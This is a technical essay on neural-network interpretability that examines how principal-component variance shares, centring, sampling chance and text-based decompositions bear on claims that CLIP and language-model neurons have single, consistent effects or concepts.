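They measured contributions with Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real image and adds up how sensitive the score is along the way. Summing over positions gave one number per channel for each of 50,000 images. They averaged these numbers within each class and counted the components needed to reach 95 per cent of the variance. The count rose with depth for both activations and contributions, and was higher for contributions.

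This doesn't mean that single channels push in many directions. Each channel's contribution for an image is one number, so a single channel has no direction for PCA to find. That number measures the channel's effect on one class score, which is usually "panda" for an image of a panda and "violin" for an image of a violin. Suppose a channel always changes the full list of class scores in the same proportions, raising "panda" by 3 for every 1 it lowers "violin". Its effect on the list is rank-one, but its contribution is positive for pandas and negative for violins. Such differences can give the population's contributions dimensions that its activations lack.

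Melander and colleagues also separated each channel's positive and negative contributions, which can occur at different positions in the same image. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. This correlation weakened with depth as channels became more consistent in sign. A variance share would not show that change because it doesn't depend on sign.

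The first component can capture most of the variance in a language model's activation vectors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports its share in Pythia-160M, a small language model, from about 66,000 vectors. The share is 5 per cent for the tokens' starting vectors, reaches 93 per cent in layers 3 to 5, falls to 45 per cent by layer 10, and is 64 per cent after layer 11, the last. In three untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 4 to 5 per cent throughout.

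Training evidently produces the dominant direction, but most tokens may not share it. The final normalisation step, which brings the tokens' vectors to a similar length and rescales their coordinates, cuts the first component's share from 64 to 6 per cent. This suggests that a few very large values, the "massive activations" of the title, account for most of the original 64 per cent.

A component can also account for most of the variance without carrying the information the model uses. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of 768 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream after block 3, but that keeping only those two ruins the model's ability to predict text. According to the paper, this happens because a direction's importance depends on its variance multiplied by the later layers' sensitivity to it, and PCA measures only the variance.

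### The 93.5 per cent axis in GPT2-XL

One high figure appears to concern individual neurons in a language model. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, studied the second MLP layer of GPT2-XL and found a first axis with 93.5 per cent of the variance. They interpret it as a sign that the different categories within a neuron partly converge. The figure comes from an "average neuron", which they constructed as follows:

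1. For each neuron, list the 100 tokens that activate it most strongly on average.
2. Find the ten neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections to it. Each token group consists of the tokens that the neuron's list shares with the list of one of these ten.
3. Keep the 463 neurons that have exactly four groups of at least six tokens.
4. For each of a neuron's 100 tokens, compute its average similarity to each group, using the model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before any processing).
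5. Rank each neuron's tokens by activation, and average the similarities at each rank over all 463 neurons.
6. Apply PCA to the resulting table, which has 100 rows and four columns.

The table records how similar the tokens that trigger a neuron are to one another, so it describes the neuron's input role and not its effects on the output. Because the table has only four columns, the first component's share also can't fall below 25 per cent.

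The averaging in step 5 is a bigger problem, because it removes whatever differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose a trend common to all the neurons and all four columns accounts for 2.2 per cent of the variance in each column, and the rest is unrelated between columns and between neurons. The first axis would then account for about 27 per cent of a single neuron's variance, barely above the minimum. Averaging 463 such neurons keeps the common trend but divides the variance of everything else by 463, so the first axis would account for 93.5 per cent of the average neuron's variance, which matches the published figure.

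The real neurons may well have more in common than that, but the study's other results also show a much weaker pattern in single neurons than in averages. In an average over 612 neurons with three groups each, the rank correlation between a token's activation and its similarity to a group was between 0.78 and 0.85. For each of 614 neurons, Pichat and colleagues also compared the ten most and ten least activating of its 100 tokens. The most activating tokens were closer to the neuron's groups in 78 per cent of neurons, but the difference was statistically significant in only 23 per cent. They also plotted some single neurons and saw the same broad trends, but did not report the first axis's share for each.

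### Single neurons in language models

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none that reported how much of an individual language-model neuron's effects the first component captures. The closest measurement is in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), which shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons and recorded the change in the probability of the correct token. For shifts of up to 10 in either direction, the change was nearly proportional to the shift, especially when the shift was small.

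This result concerns the probability of one token, so it can't show whether a neuron moves the rest of the vocabulary in a consistent direction. The researchers also averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so a neuron that raised the correct token's probability on one prompt and lowered it on another would still look perfectly linear. To find how much the first component captures, one would have to record a neuron's effect on the scores of all tokens over many prompts and apply PCA to those measurements.

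The indirect effect of such a neuron probably varies with context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that later layers respond strongly to changes along only a few directions in the activations, and these directions depend on context. A neuron that always writes the same vector could therefore have a large effect in one sentence and almost none in another.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines context coherence, a related measure of whether a small change along a direction has the same effects in different contexts. Researchers could in principle compute it for a neuron's output weights. The paper also proves that a direction selected by averaging the network's sensitivity over contexts can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. High population shares like those in Pythia therefore can't substitute for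 measuring a neuron's effects directly.

### The figures side by side

Only the first three rows below describe the effects of single neurons on a model's output, and only the first two give variance shares.

| Unit | Kind of effect | Model | Figure | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Second-order | CLIP ViT-B-32, layer 9 | First component: 48.2% of variance (Gandelsman and colleagues) | The reference figure for the other rows |
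| One neuron | Indirect | CLIP ViT-B-32, layer 9 | First component: 11.0% of variance (Gandelsman and colleagues) | Same neurons, but includes all later reactions |
| One neuron | Contribution through all heads of the pooling layer | CLIP RN50x16 and RN50x64 | One component gives 66.9% accuracy against 70.7%, and 71.0% against 73.9% (Bu and Gandelsman) | Similar effect, but accuracy instead of variance |
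| One attention head | Direct | Five large vision transformers | First component: about 50% of variance in early layers, 10% in late ones (Basile and colleagues) | Combines material from many neurons |
| One attention head | Head's output | Language models including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 | First component: 44–53% of variance on one dataset (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*) | Selected heads, with two kinds of run pooled |
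| One whole MLP layer | Direct | Five large vision transformers | First component: 1–85% of variance (Basile and colleagues) | Low shares arise even when every neuron is rank-one |
| All channels in a layer | Contribution to the top class score | ResNet-50 | More components than activations need for 95% of variance (Melander and colleagues) | Shows which channels act together |
| All activations in a layer | None (activations only) | Pythia-160M | First component: 5–93% of variance (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) | A few huge values probably dominate |
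| Residual stream | None (activations only) | GPT-2, after block 3 | First two components: 90% of variance (*Variance Is Not Importance*) | Keeping only these ruins the model's predictions |
| Average of 463 neurons | None (similarity between input tokens) | GPT2-XL, second MLP layer | First component: 93.5% of variance (Pichat and colleagues) | Averaging removes differences between neurons |

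## How much of a dominant direction is built in by the architecture or the calculation?

A neuron can have a high variance share for reasons unrelated to a consistent role. Some effects lie on a single line because of how researchers define them. Others can span only a few directions because few attention heads come after the neuron. The choice of images can also raise or lower the share, and the first direction can depend on whether researchers subtract the mean.

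### Effects that are rank-one by definition

A neuron's direct effect is rank-one because its output weights are the same for every image. The first component's share is therefore 100 per cent whatever makes the neuron fire, even in an untrained network with random weights.

Normalisation barely changes this. It rescales the neuron's term by an amount that depends on the image, but does not change its direction. It also subtracts an average from the whole vector, and Gandelsman and colleagues divide that average equally among all the neurons that could have contributed to it. This gives each neuron a small extra term along a second direction.

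Bu and Gandelsman report as a finding that neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet "can be approximated by a single direction". The same algebra applies to their own equations for a pair's contribution to the output.

```
r(I) =  [ sum over tokens i of  a_i(I) × z_i(I) ]  ×  W_n

a_i(I)  the head's attention weight on token i
z_i(I)  the neuron's activation at token i
W_n     the neuron's row in the head's value-output matrix
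```

The paper uses *z*ᵢ for the token's whole vector, but the product is valid only if *z*ᵢ is the single entry that belongs to the neuron. The bracketed term is then one number, and *W*ₙ is the same for every image, so the contribution is exactly rank-one for any weights. The rebuilt pairs were therefore certain to have perfect accuracy, which confirms only that the code works. A pair's direction can be read directly from the weight matrix, without images or PCA.

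The contrast between one-dimensional pairs and multi-dimensional neurons is weak evidence that pairs are the more natural unit, because any sum of fixed vectors with varying coefficients splits into rank-one terms. Neurons in the transformer version of CLIP would also split into rank-one pairs. Bu and Gandelsman's other results, such as the finding that a small number of pairs account for most of the output, do not follow from the algebra and had to be measured.

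### One direction for each later head

A whole neuron's second-order effect has more freedom. Grouped by head, for a neuron with *H* later heads, it is

φ(*I*) = *c*₁(*I*) × *v*₁ + *c*₂(*I*) × *v*₂ + … + *c*_H(*I*) × *v*_H

Here *v*ₕ is the fixed vector for head *h*, and the coefficient *c*ₕ(*I*) combines the neuron's activations with that head's attention weights. The effects therefore span at most *H* directions, apart from small normalisation terms.

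In ViT-B-32, each attention layer has 12 heads. The neurons of layer 9 are followed by two attention layers (24 heads) if the layers are numbered from zero, or three (36 heads) if they are numbered from one. Gandelsman and colleagues name layers 9 to 11 as the attention layers with the largest direct effects, which suggests that they number from zero and that layer 11 is the last of the twelve. With 24 heads, the effects of a layer 9 neuron occupy at most 24 of the 512 dimensions in the joint image-text space, so the first component's share is at least 1/24, or 4.2 per cent.

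Whether the share rises above that minimum depends largely on the later heads. Suppose two heads follow a neuron that fires on one patch, and one head always gives this patch five times as much attention as the other. With attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1, an activation of 1 produces 0.5 *v*₁ + 0.1 *v*₂. With weights of 0.2 and 0.04, it produces 0.2 *v*₁ + 0.04 *v*₂. Both are multiples of 5 *v*₁ + *v*₂. In general, if the coefficients keep fixed proportions, so that *c*ₕ(*I*) = *s*(*I*) × *q*ₕ for fixed numbers *q*ₕ, then φ(*I*) is *s*(*I*) times a fixed vector and the effects are exactly rank-one. This holds even if *v*₁ and *v*₂ point towards unrelated things.

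The share falls as the proportions become less steady. A simple model shows how quickly. Let 24 heads have fixed vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and let the neuron fire on a single patch. Each head's attention weight on that patch varies independently around the same average. The first component's share, with the mean subtracted, is then

```
share = (24u + r) / (24 × (u + r))

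u = variance of the activation / average squared activation
r = variance of an attention weight / square of its average
```

| Standard deviation of each attention weight | Share if the activation varies a lot | Share if the activation varies little |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 100% |
| Half its average | 68% | 28% |
| Equal to its average | 36% | 11% |
| Twice its average | 15% | 6% |

The activation's standard deviation equals its average in the middle column and is 30 per cent of its average in the right-hand column. The share depends on how much both the activation and the attention vary. A change in the activation scales the contributions of all the heads together, which stretches the effects along one line, while differences in attention scatter them. A neuron whose activation varies widely can therefore reach 36 per cent even when the heads fluctuate independently by as much as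 their own average.

An attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention whatever the image shows, could also keep the proportions steady. Bu and Gandelsman found one in CLIP-ResNet, and it was always the last token. If most heads give that token a large and fairly constant weight, then much of a neuron's contribution comes from its activation there, passed through the heads in nearly fixed proportions. This would raise the first component's share for every neuron that is active at the last position, but the increase would reflect little about the neuron itself. Bu and Gandelsman do not report how much of the contributions passes through the sink.

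### The share that chance produces

If 24 directions had equal variance, each would hold 4.2 per cent of the total, but a measured first component would hold more. PCA finds the direction in which the sampled images happen to vary most, so random unevenness in the sample produces an apparently dominant direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this with data that have no preferred direction. The eigenvalues still spread out, in a pattern that Marchenko and Pastur described in 1967. With 100 rows and 24 columns of independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, the eigenvalues range from about 0.26 to about 2.2, so the largest is more than eight times the smallest even though the true variances are equal.

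*A spectral theory for Wright’s inbreeding coefficients and related quantities*, a paper on population genetics, turns the upper end of this range into a share of the variance. For *L* equal, independent directions and *n* samples, the first component's expected share is about

(1/√*L* + 1/√(*n* − 1))²

For 24 directions and 100 images, this is (0.204 + 0.101)², or 9.3 per cent. The table gives the corresponding figures for other layers of ViT-B-32, numbered from zero.

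| Neurons in | Later heads | Equal shares | Chance share, 100 images | Chance share, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 12 | 8.3% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Layer 9 | 24 | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Layer 8 | 36 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Layer 0 | 132 | 0.8% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Neurons in later layers should thus look more one-dimensional even if their roles are the same. In the smaller CLIP-ResNet model, where 48 heads follow each neuron and the components come from 50 images, the chance share is 8.2 per cent, about four times the equal share.

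These formulas describe very large tables, but they also work for small ones. The related Tracy–Widom law describes how far the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around its expected value. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, a paper on gene data, notes that this law held well even for 20 variables and 5 samples. Under the law, a table of 100 images and 24 equal directions would give a first share above 10 per cent only about once in a hundred tries. The published share is far higher, at 48.2 per cent.

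The chance figures also change the comparison with indirect effects, where the first component's share was only 11.0 per cent. An indirect effect does not have to pass through 24 fixed vectors, so it can vary in all 512 dimensions of the joint space. With 100 images, its chance share is 2.1 per cent, and both published shares are about five times chance. If the calculation used all 5,000 or so images, the share is roughly 32 times chance for indirect effects and 10 times for second-order effects. These ratios are an imperfect measure because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. Still, some of the gap between 48.2 and 11.0 per cent exists because the second-order effect has fewer directions available, and Gandelsman and colleagues do not adjust for this when they count the higher share as an advantage.

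### Shuffled and random-weight controls

The formula for chance assumes that directions are equal and independent. In practice, some heads have longer vectors than others, some vectors nearly coincide, and a few images produce much larger effects than the rest. A researcher can instead build a baseline by shuffling the data.

Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, analyses the most popular version of this idea, called parallel analysis. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets it out as a short algorithm:

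1. Subtract the mean from each column of the table.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately. Every column keeps its own values, but they no longer line up with the values in other columns.
3. Repeat the shuffle several times, 19 by default, and run PCA on each shuffled table.
4. Keep the first component if it is larger in the real table than in every shuffled one. If so, compare the second component with the shuffled second components, and carry on until one fails.

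A table whose columns are unrelated has a one-in-20 chance of ranking above all 19 of its shuffled copies, which is the usual 5 per cent standard in statistics.

For a neuron's effects, the result of the shuffling test depends on which columns are shuffled. If the columns are the 512 coordinates of the joint space, shuffling each one separately would scatter the effects over all 512 dimensions, although the real effects can occupy only 24. With 100 images, the shuffled tables would have a first share of about 2 per cent. A neuron whose effects varied equally through 24 unrelated heads would have a first share of about 9 per cent, so it would pass the test easily, purely because of the architecture.

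A better table has one column for each later head, containing its coefficients *c*ₕ(*I*). The control shuffles each column separately, multiplies the coefficients by the fixed vectors *v*ₕ again, and runs PCA on the result. This keeps the number of heads, the lengths and angles of their vectors, and the range of each head's coefficients, and removes only the tendency of the heads to rise and fall together. If a single head with a very variable contribution produces the dominant direction, the shuffled tables will have the same dominant direction, and the control will correctly show no coordination between heads.

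A stricter control would keep the activation in place and shuffle only the attention. For a neuron that fires on one patch, this means dividing each coefficient by the activation, shuffling the results, and multiplying by the activation again. In the simple model above, with attention and activation both varying by as much as their averages, shuffling the coefficients would reduce the share to chance. Shuffling only the attention would leave it at 36 per cent, because the heads' attention already varies independently in that model. The stricter control tests whether the heads' attention varies together, apart from the effect of the activation they share.

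Most of the known weaknesses of parallel analysis make it too strict. Dobriban proves that it finds sufficiently large components when a table has many columns and each component involves more than a few of them. With few columns, as in a table of 24 heads and thousands of images, shuffling tends to overestimate the noise, so the method can miss smaller components. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated tables with 2,000 rows, 200 columns and 12 true components. Making one component six times as strong as the others raised the largest values in the shuffled tables, which makes the weaker components harder to detect. Noise with more extreme values had a similar effect.

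CLIP neurons have large effects on fewer than 2 per cent of images, so their coefficients probably contain many extreme values. Jha's remedy is to replace every entry with its rank within its column before running the analysis. A first component that passes the ordinary test despite these problems is fairly safe evidence of coordination, but one that fails may still be real.

However, a component can pass the test without being meaningful. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* describes how researchers look for groups of brain cells that fire together. They can shift each cell's recording in time by a random amount, which keeps the cell's own rhythm but breaks its timing relative to other cells, or use the Marchenko–Pastur range as a quicker threshold. The quicker threshold produced some spurious groups in which no cell was strongly involved, and these had to be removed with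 an extra test.

Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions. They used Pythia language models of many sizes and randomised the weights in several ways. In many settings, automatic explanations of the learned directions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The team recommends using randomised baselines routinely.

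*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random model on most measures, though only slightly better on automatic explanations. Those from the random model scored higher on one measure, which tests whether changing a few learned directions disrupts the detection of one class and not others. *SAEBench* warns that this comparison may mislead, because detection was worse in the random model from the start.

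A version of CLIP with random weights would give 100 per cent for direct effects and for neuron-head pairs, because the algebra requires it. It might also give a very high share for second-order effects. Attention in a newly initialised transformer is typically close to uniform, and ViT-B-32 has 50 tokens, so each head would give each token a weight of about 0.02. All the coefficients *c*ₕ(*I*) would then be nearly equal to the neuron's average activation, and the effects would lie almost on one line. An untrained network could therefore look more one-dimensional than a trained one, whose attention weights tokens less equally. Further evidence would be needed to show that a high share in a trained network results from learning.

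Neither CLIP study reports a shuffled or random-weight control for its claims about single directions. Gandelsman and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline in a different experiment, which generated misleading images from concepts that neurons share. That baseline tests whether the chosen neurons matter for a particular confusion, so it doesn't help interpret the share of variance that a single direction explains.

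### Subtracting the mean can replace one direction with another

Suppose a neuron has two equally strong uses. It pushes the output one unit along the horizontal axis on 80 per cent of inputs, and one unit along the vertical axis on the other 20 per cent.

If we do not subtract the mean, the first direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length. It fully captures the common use but none of the rare one, because a push of (0, 1) has no horizontal part.

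The mean effect is (0.8, 0.2). Subtracting it turns the common push into (0.2, −0.2) and the rare push into (−0.8, 0.8). Both are multiples of (1, −1), so the first component now has a share of 100 per cent. It points along the difference between the two uses, and the neuron never pushes in that direction. The component and the mean together reproduce every effect exactly, but the 100 per cent share does not show that the neuron has a single use. Words near (1, −1) would describe the difference between the two uses rather than either use.

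Two fixed pushes always lie on a line through the origin once the mean is subtracted, so one component accounts for all the variance. Three equally common pushes of the same strength at right angles would leave two components, each with 50 per cent of the variance. In general, centring can make a neuron appear to have one fewer use than it does.

When pushes vary in strength, as real ones do, centring may change the dominant direction while barely changing its share. Suppose each push in the example has a strength of either 0.5 or 1.5, equally often. Without centring, the dominant direction is still (1, 0), with a share of 80 per cent. With centring, the share is 81 per cent, but the direction is roughly (0.84, −0.54), which again sets one use against the other.

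General results explain the difference. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) proves that the first uncentred direction tends towards the mean. In the 80/20 example, the two are 14 degrees apart. Kim and You show that the uncentred direction must lie close to the mean when the mean is long enough relative to the gap between the largest and smallest variances. When the first centred component is parallel to the mean, the first uncentred component also includes the mean's squared length, which inflates its share.

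The CLIP-ResNet results may depend on whether the data were centred. Bu and Gandelsman say they used singular value decomposition to obtain their components, but do not mention subtracting the mean first. If they did not, each neuron's first direction would lean towards its average contribution. Their reconstruction already adds that average as a constant, so the first component would be partly redundant. Kim and You discuss a rule of thumb for uncentred data, which is to skip the first direction and start from the second, and find it approximately sound when the mean is large. The second component's large contribution to accuracy in CLIP-ResNet might therefore be partly a result of missing centring, and whole neurons might be closer to one-dimensional than Bu and Gandelsman conclude. Their neuron-head pairs would not be affected, because a pair's mean lies along its only direction.

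### Fitting only on the largest effects

Both CLIP studies computed their components from the images on which a neuron's effect was largest. *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (Cooley, Sabourin and Wixson, 2026) defends a similar choice for data such as floods and financial crashes. Ordinary PCA describes how data vary around their centre, so it is poorly suited to rare, extreme events. The paper's method keeps only the longest vectors, divides each by its length so that the very longest don't dominate, and runs PCA without subtracting the mean. Focusing on the largest effects makes sense for a neuron that matters on fewer than 2 per cent of images, but neither CLIP study describes dividing by length.

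Whether centring matters depends on this selection. Suppose the neuron in the 80/20 example is silent on 98 per cent of all images, and its two uses occur in the same proportions on the rest.

| Images in the calculation | Mean subtracted? | First direction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with an effect | No | The common use | 80% |
| Only those with an effect | Yes | The contrast between the uses | 100% |
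| All | No | The common use | 80% |
| All | Yes | Almost exactly the common use | 80% |

Subtracting the mean changes almost nothing when all images are included, because the many images on which the neuron is silent keep the mean close to zero. The mean is large over the selected images, so subtracting it there produces a different dominant direction. A study that selects images by vector length therefore has particular reason to state whether it subtracted the mean.

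Selection can also raise the first component's share directly. Suppose a neuron's effects form a bell-shaped cloud around zero, with twice as much variance along one axis as along the other. The first component's share is 67 per cent over all images, but about 85 per cent among the 2 per cent of images with the longest effects, because long effects are more likely to lie along the longer axis. Selection by length therefore exaggerates an existing difference in variance, but if the variances were equal, it would favour no direction.

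Keeping only the images with the largest effects can remove one of a neuron's uses from the sample. Suppose a neuron pushes with strength 10 in one direction on 100 images, and with strength 5 at right angles to it on another 400. Each use accounts for half the total squared length. If a researcher keeps the 100 images with the largest effects, all of them show the stronger use. The fitted direction then misses a use that occurs four times as often, and a share calculated on the same 100 images would not reveal it. A researcher could detect this by computing the share on images not used in the fit, or by drawing images from several ranges of effect size.

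### What remains of the 48.2 per cent

The figure for layer 9 is more than five times the 9.3 per cent expected from 24 equal directions and 100 images, and the gap is even larger if Gandelsman and colleagues used all their images. Sampling chance therefore can't explain why these neurons' effects favour one direction.

Either coordination among heads or a single influential head could produce a dominant direction. If one head's contribution had a standard deviation 4.6 times that of each of the other 23, the first component would explain 48.2 per cent of the variance even if all the heads varied independently. The direction would then mostly be that head's fixed vector. The layer-wide average could also combine neurons whose heads are coordinated with neurons dominated by a single head.

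In the simple model with a widely varying activation, a share of 48.2 per cent corresponds to attention weights that typically differ from their average by 77 per cent of that average. If the activation varies little, as it might among images selected for their large effects, the same share corresponds to a typical difference of 31 per cent. We can therefore infer from this share that attention is steady to some degree, but not how steady it is.

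If the published calculation did not subtract the mean, the figure is less impressive. Suppose the activation is constant and the 24 coefficients vary independently, each with a standard deviation equal to its positive average. The uncentred first share would then be 25/48, or 52 per cent, which is higher than the published figure. The neuron would still have a consistent average effect, but its effects on individual images would vary around that average in no preferred direction.

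On either reading, the neurons' effects are more regular than the number of heads requires, and it is reasonable to treat that regularity as a real property of the trained network. The regularity is in how later heads pass on the neuron's output. A neuron that fires for both ships and cars would get the same share as one that fires only for ships, if the activations varied in the same way and the heads kept the same proportions.

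## Does one direction mean one concept?

A direction that summarises a neuron's effects well may still combine several concepts. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for these concepts by rebuilding each CLIP neuron's first principal component from words and phrases.

### From a direction to a list of texts

They looked for a few texts whose vectors, each multiplied by a weight, add up to roughly the neuron's direction *r*:

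```
r  ≈  γ1 × t1  +  γ2 × t2  +  ...  +  γm × tm

t1 ... tm   CLIP's vectors for m texts chosen from a large pool
γ1 ... γm   their weights, which can be positive or negative
```

To choose the texts, they used orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that adds one text at a time. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), which applies the same method to CLIP's text vectors, sets out the steps:

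1. Start with the whole direction as the residual, meaning the part that still needs explaining.
2. Find the text whose vector has the largest inner product with the residual, ignoring the sign, and add it to the list.
3. Refit the weights of all the texts on the list, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the original direction.
4. Subtract that sum from the original direction to get a new residual, and return to step 2 until the list has *m* texts.

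After each refit, the residual is at right angles to every text already on the list, so the next text must add something new.

A small example shows how much the result depends on the pool. Suppose that, in two dimensions, "yacht" is (1, 0), "cabriolet" is (0, 1) and "vehicle" is (0.71, 0.71), and a neuron's direction is (0.8, 0.6). If the pool contains only the first two words, the method returns 0.8 × yacht + 0.6 × cabriolet, and the neuron seems to mix two concepts. If the pool also contains "vehicle", the method picks that word first because it has the largest inner product with the neuron's direction, 0.99. Only a small correction is then needed to get the same direction as before, using either 0.85 × vehicle + 0.2 × yacht or 1.13 × vehicle − 0.2 × cabriolet.

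Gandelsman and colleagues tried three pools of text: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions. To get the descriptions, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 40 characteristics of the images in each ImageNet class, without naming the class. They then replaced every neuron's direction in layer 9 with a version rebuilt from 4 to 128 texts, and measured accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. Accuracy approached the original model's only at 128 texts per neuron. Image descriptions worked better than single words when there were few texts per neuron, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew.

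A list of 128 texts can approximate almost any direction, so good accuracy at that length doesn't mean that each neuron has 128 concepts. Suppose the pool held 30,000 random vectors in 512 dimensions. If we took the 128 that best matched an arbitrary direction and fitted their weights, their weighted sum would have a cosine similarity of about 0.88 to that direction, and matching pursuit would typically do better. Real text vectors overlap more than random ones, so they would probably fit less well. Still, good accuracy at 128 texts is weak evidence that the texts describe the neuron.

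In the neuron study, Gandelsman and colleagues compared only the three text pools. A pool of random vectors would have been a useful control. Their 2023 study of attention heads included one, and image descriptions preserved more accuracy than random vectors at every list size.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, approximated CLIP's complete image representations using either 15,000 words and short phrases or random vectors. The words and phrases often matched the original representations no better than the random vectors did, as measured by cosine similarity, but gave much better classification. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP's representations contain a lot of non-semantic "noise" as well as information about what is in the picture. If the same is true of neurons' directions, a list of texts could preserve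 accuracy and still leave much of a direction undescribed.

### What the lists contain

The published lists show only the four leading texts out of 128. These are from layer 9 of ViT-B-32, with the image descriptions shortened:

| Neuron | Leading common words | Some leading image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | + snowy, + frost, + closings, + advent | + falling snowflakes, + a person in extreme weather, − a bucket on a construction site |
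| 2914 | + motorhome, + yacht, + cirrus, + cabriolet | + a stretch limousine, + a pinstriped suit, + a Bullmastiff's neck folds |
| 1517 | + bus, − filings, − percussion, + wheelchairs | + a chair with a foot pedal, + graffiti on a train, − snow-capped mountains |
| 974 | + runners, + races, − dolphin, + expiration | − a race, − a running dog, + a hammerhead shark |

Neuron 4 has the most coherent list. Even "closings" and "advent" fit a winter theme, since snow closes schools and Advent falls in December. Neuron 2914 writes towards both a boat and a type of car, and the images where it has the largest effects also include cars and boats. When Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the top 50 images for neurons like this one instead of the top ten, they found concepts missing from the four leading texts.

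In one list for neuron 974, "races" has a positive weight, while in the other, the description of a race has a negative one. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two lists may come from calculations that happened to return opposite signs. If every sign in one list is reversed, the lists largely agree, with races at one end of the direction and sea animals at the other. This neuron's direction may therefore describe a contrast between two uses, as can happen when PCA subtracts the mean.

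Other negative weights may have no meaning. Bhalla and colleagues note that few concepts have a natural opposite (there is no "minus tiger"), and that even antonyms are not opposite vectors in CLIP. They also found that CLIP's text vectors lie within a cone, so the vectors share a component. If a neuron's direction contains little of that component, some weights must be negative to cancel it, whatever the words mean. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average text vector and allowing only positive weights. Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe subtracting an average, so "percussion" and "filings" may be on neuron 1517's list mainly to balance the other terms.

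### Do the mixed concepts affect what CLIP does?

A text can appear on a list because it improves the sum's fit, even if its concept has no influence on the model's behaviour. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore tested whether mixed concepts could make CLIP misclassify images. They used the lists to find concepts that share neurons with a wrong class, then used generative models to make pictures combining those concepts with an object from the right class. They then had CLIP classify each picture as one of the two classes.

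They repeated each test three times. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Object shown → wrong answer | Concepts from shared neurons | Best of three baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 (1.9) | 2.8 (3.7) |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 (0.5) | 6.3 (4.8) |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 (4.5) | 5.0 (2.9) |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) |
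| Ship → automobile | 7.0 (4.5) | 1.3 (1.9) |

One baseline took concepts from random neurons, and another took them from lists based on indirect effects. The last used the words closest to the difference between the two class names, without using neurons. The shared-neuron concepts had the highest average in all five tasks, but their lead was well above the variation between repeats only for dogs misclassified as deer and ships misclassified as trucks.

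A concept fools CLIP in the way the study proposes only if it activates certain neurons and those neurons push the image towards the wrong class. The test therefore supports using the text lists as a guide to the input and output roles of groups of neurons. It is less informative about a single neuron, because the concepts came from the combined lists of 100 neurons at a time.

The results also don't show that the concepts sharing a neuron are unrelated. If CLIP mistook a dog in a snowy forest for a deer, it might be because deer often appear in such forests in its training images. A neuron that responded to both deer and forests would then reflect a real association. Gandelsman and colleagues also removed by hand any images that included the wrong class or lacked the right one, and these judgements can be uncertain when an animal is partly hidden.

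At least 77% of the images failed to fool CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute some failures to the generative models, which can leave out objects they were prompted to include. Interactions between neurons may have caused others.

### Exactly one direction, and still mixed

The first component omits about half the variation in the effects of the layer 9 neurons. If this omission explains the mixed lists, a neuron whose effects lay perfectly on one line should have one concept. The neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet are a direct test, because each pair's contribution is rank-one by construction.

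Bu and Gandelsman used the same matching-pursuit method to describe each pair with 64 of the 30,000 most common words. They also looked at the ImageNet images to which each neuron and pair contributed most.

| Unit | Leading words and weights | Images with the largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 624 | wings (+1.73), butterfly (+1.69), kite (+1.20) | Butterflies |
| Neuron 624 with head 21 | butterfly (+2.64), roses (−1.17), grizzlies (+0.91) | Mostly clothing with butterflies on it |
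| Neuron 2384 | kobe (+1.00), alfa (−0.98), redmond (+0.91) | Routers |
| Neuron 2384 with head 35 | routers (+2.10), tutorials (−0.99), spur (−0.94) | Mostly routers |

Bu and Gandelsman chose the butterfly pair because its direction was the closest of all to the word "butterfly", and the router pair from four random ones. In both cases, the pair has a clearer leading word than the neuron. They also examined six random neurons from a group of thirty whose directions closely matched some common word. Each of the six neurons had several pairs that specialised in part of its concept. Neurons without a close match to any word may divide less clearly into parts.

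Even so, Bu and Gandelsman write that "neuron-head pairs remain polysemantic" and list this among the limitations of their approach. They note that the butterfly pair and the router pair each have a top image that shows something different.

Also, none of the butterfly pair's leading words relates to clothing, and the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". This makes sense if the pair's output role is to write towards "butterfly". Only the size of its contribution changes from image to image. If head 21 attends mainly to clothing, the contribution will be large for a butterfly on a shirt and small for one on a flower, but no description of the direction could show this difference.

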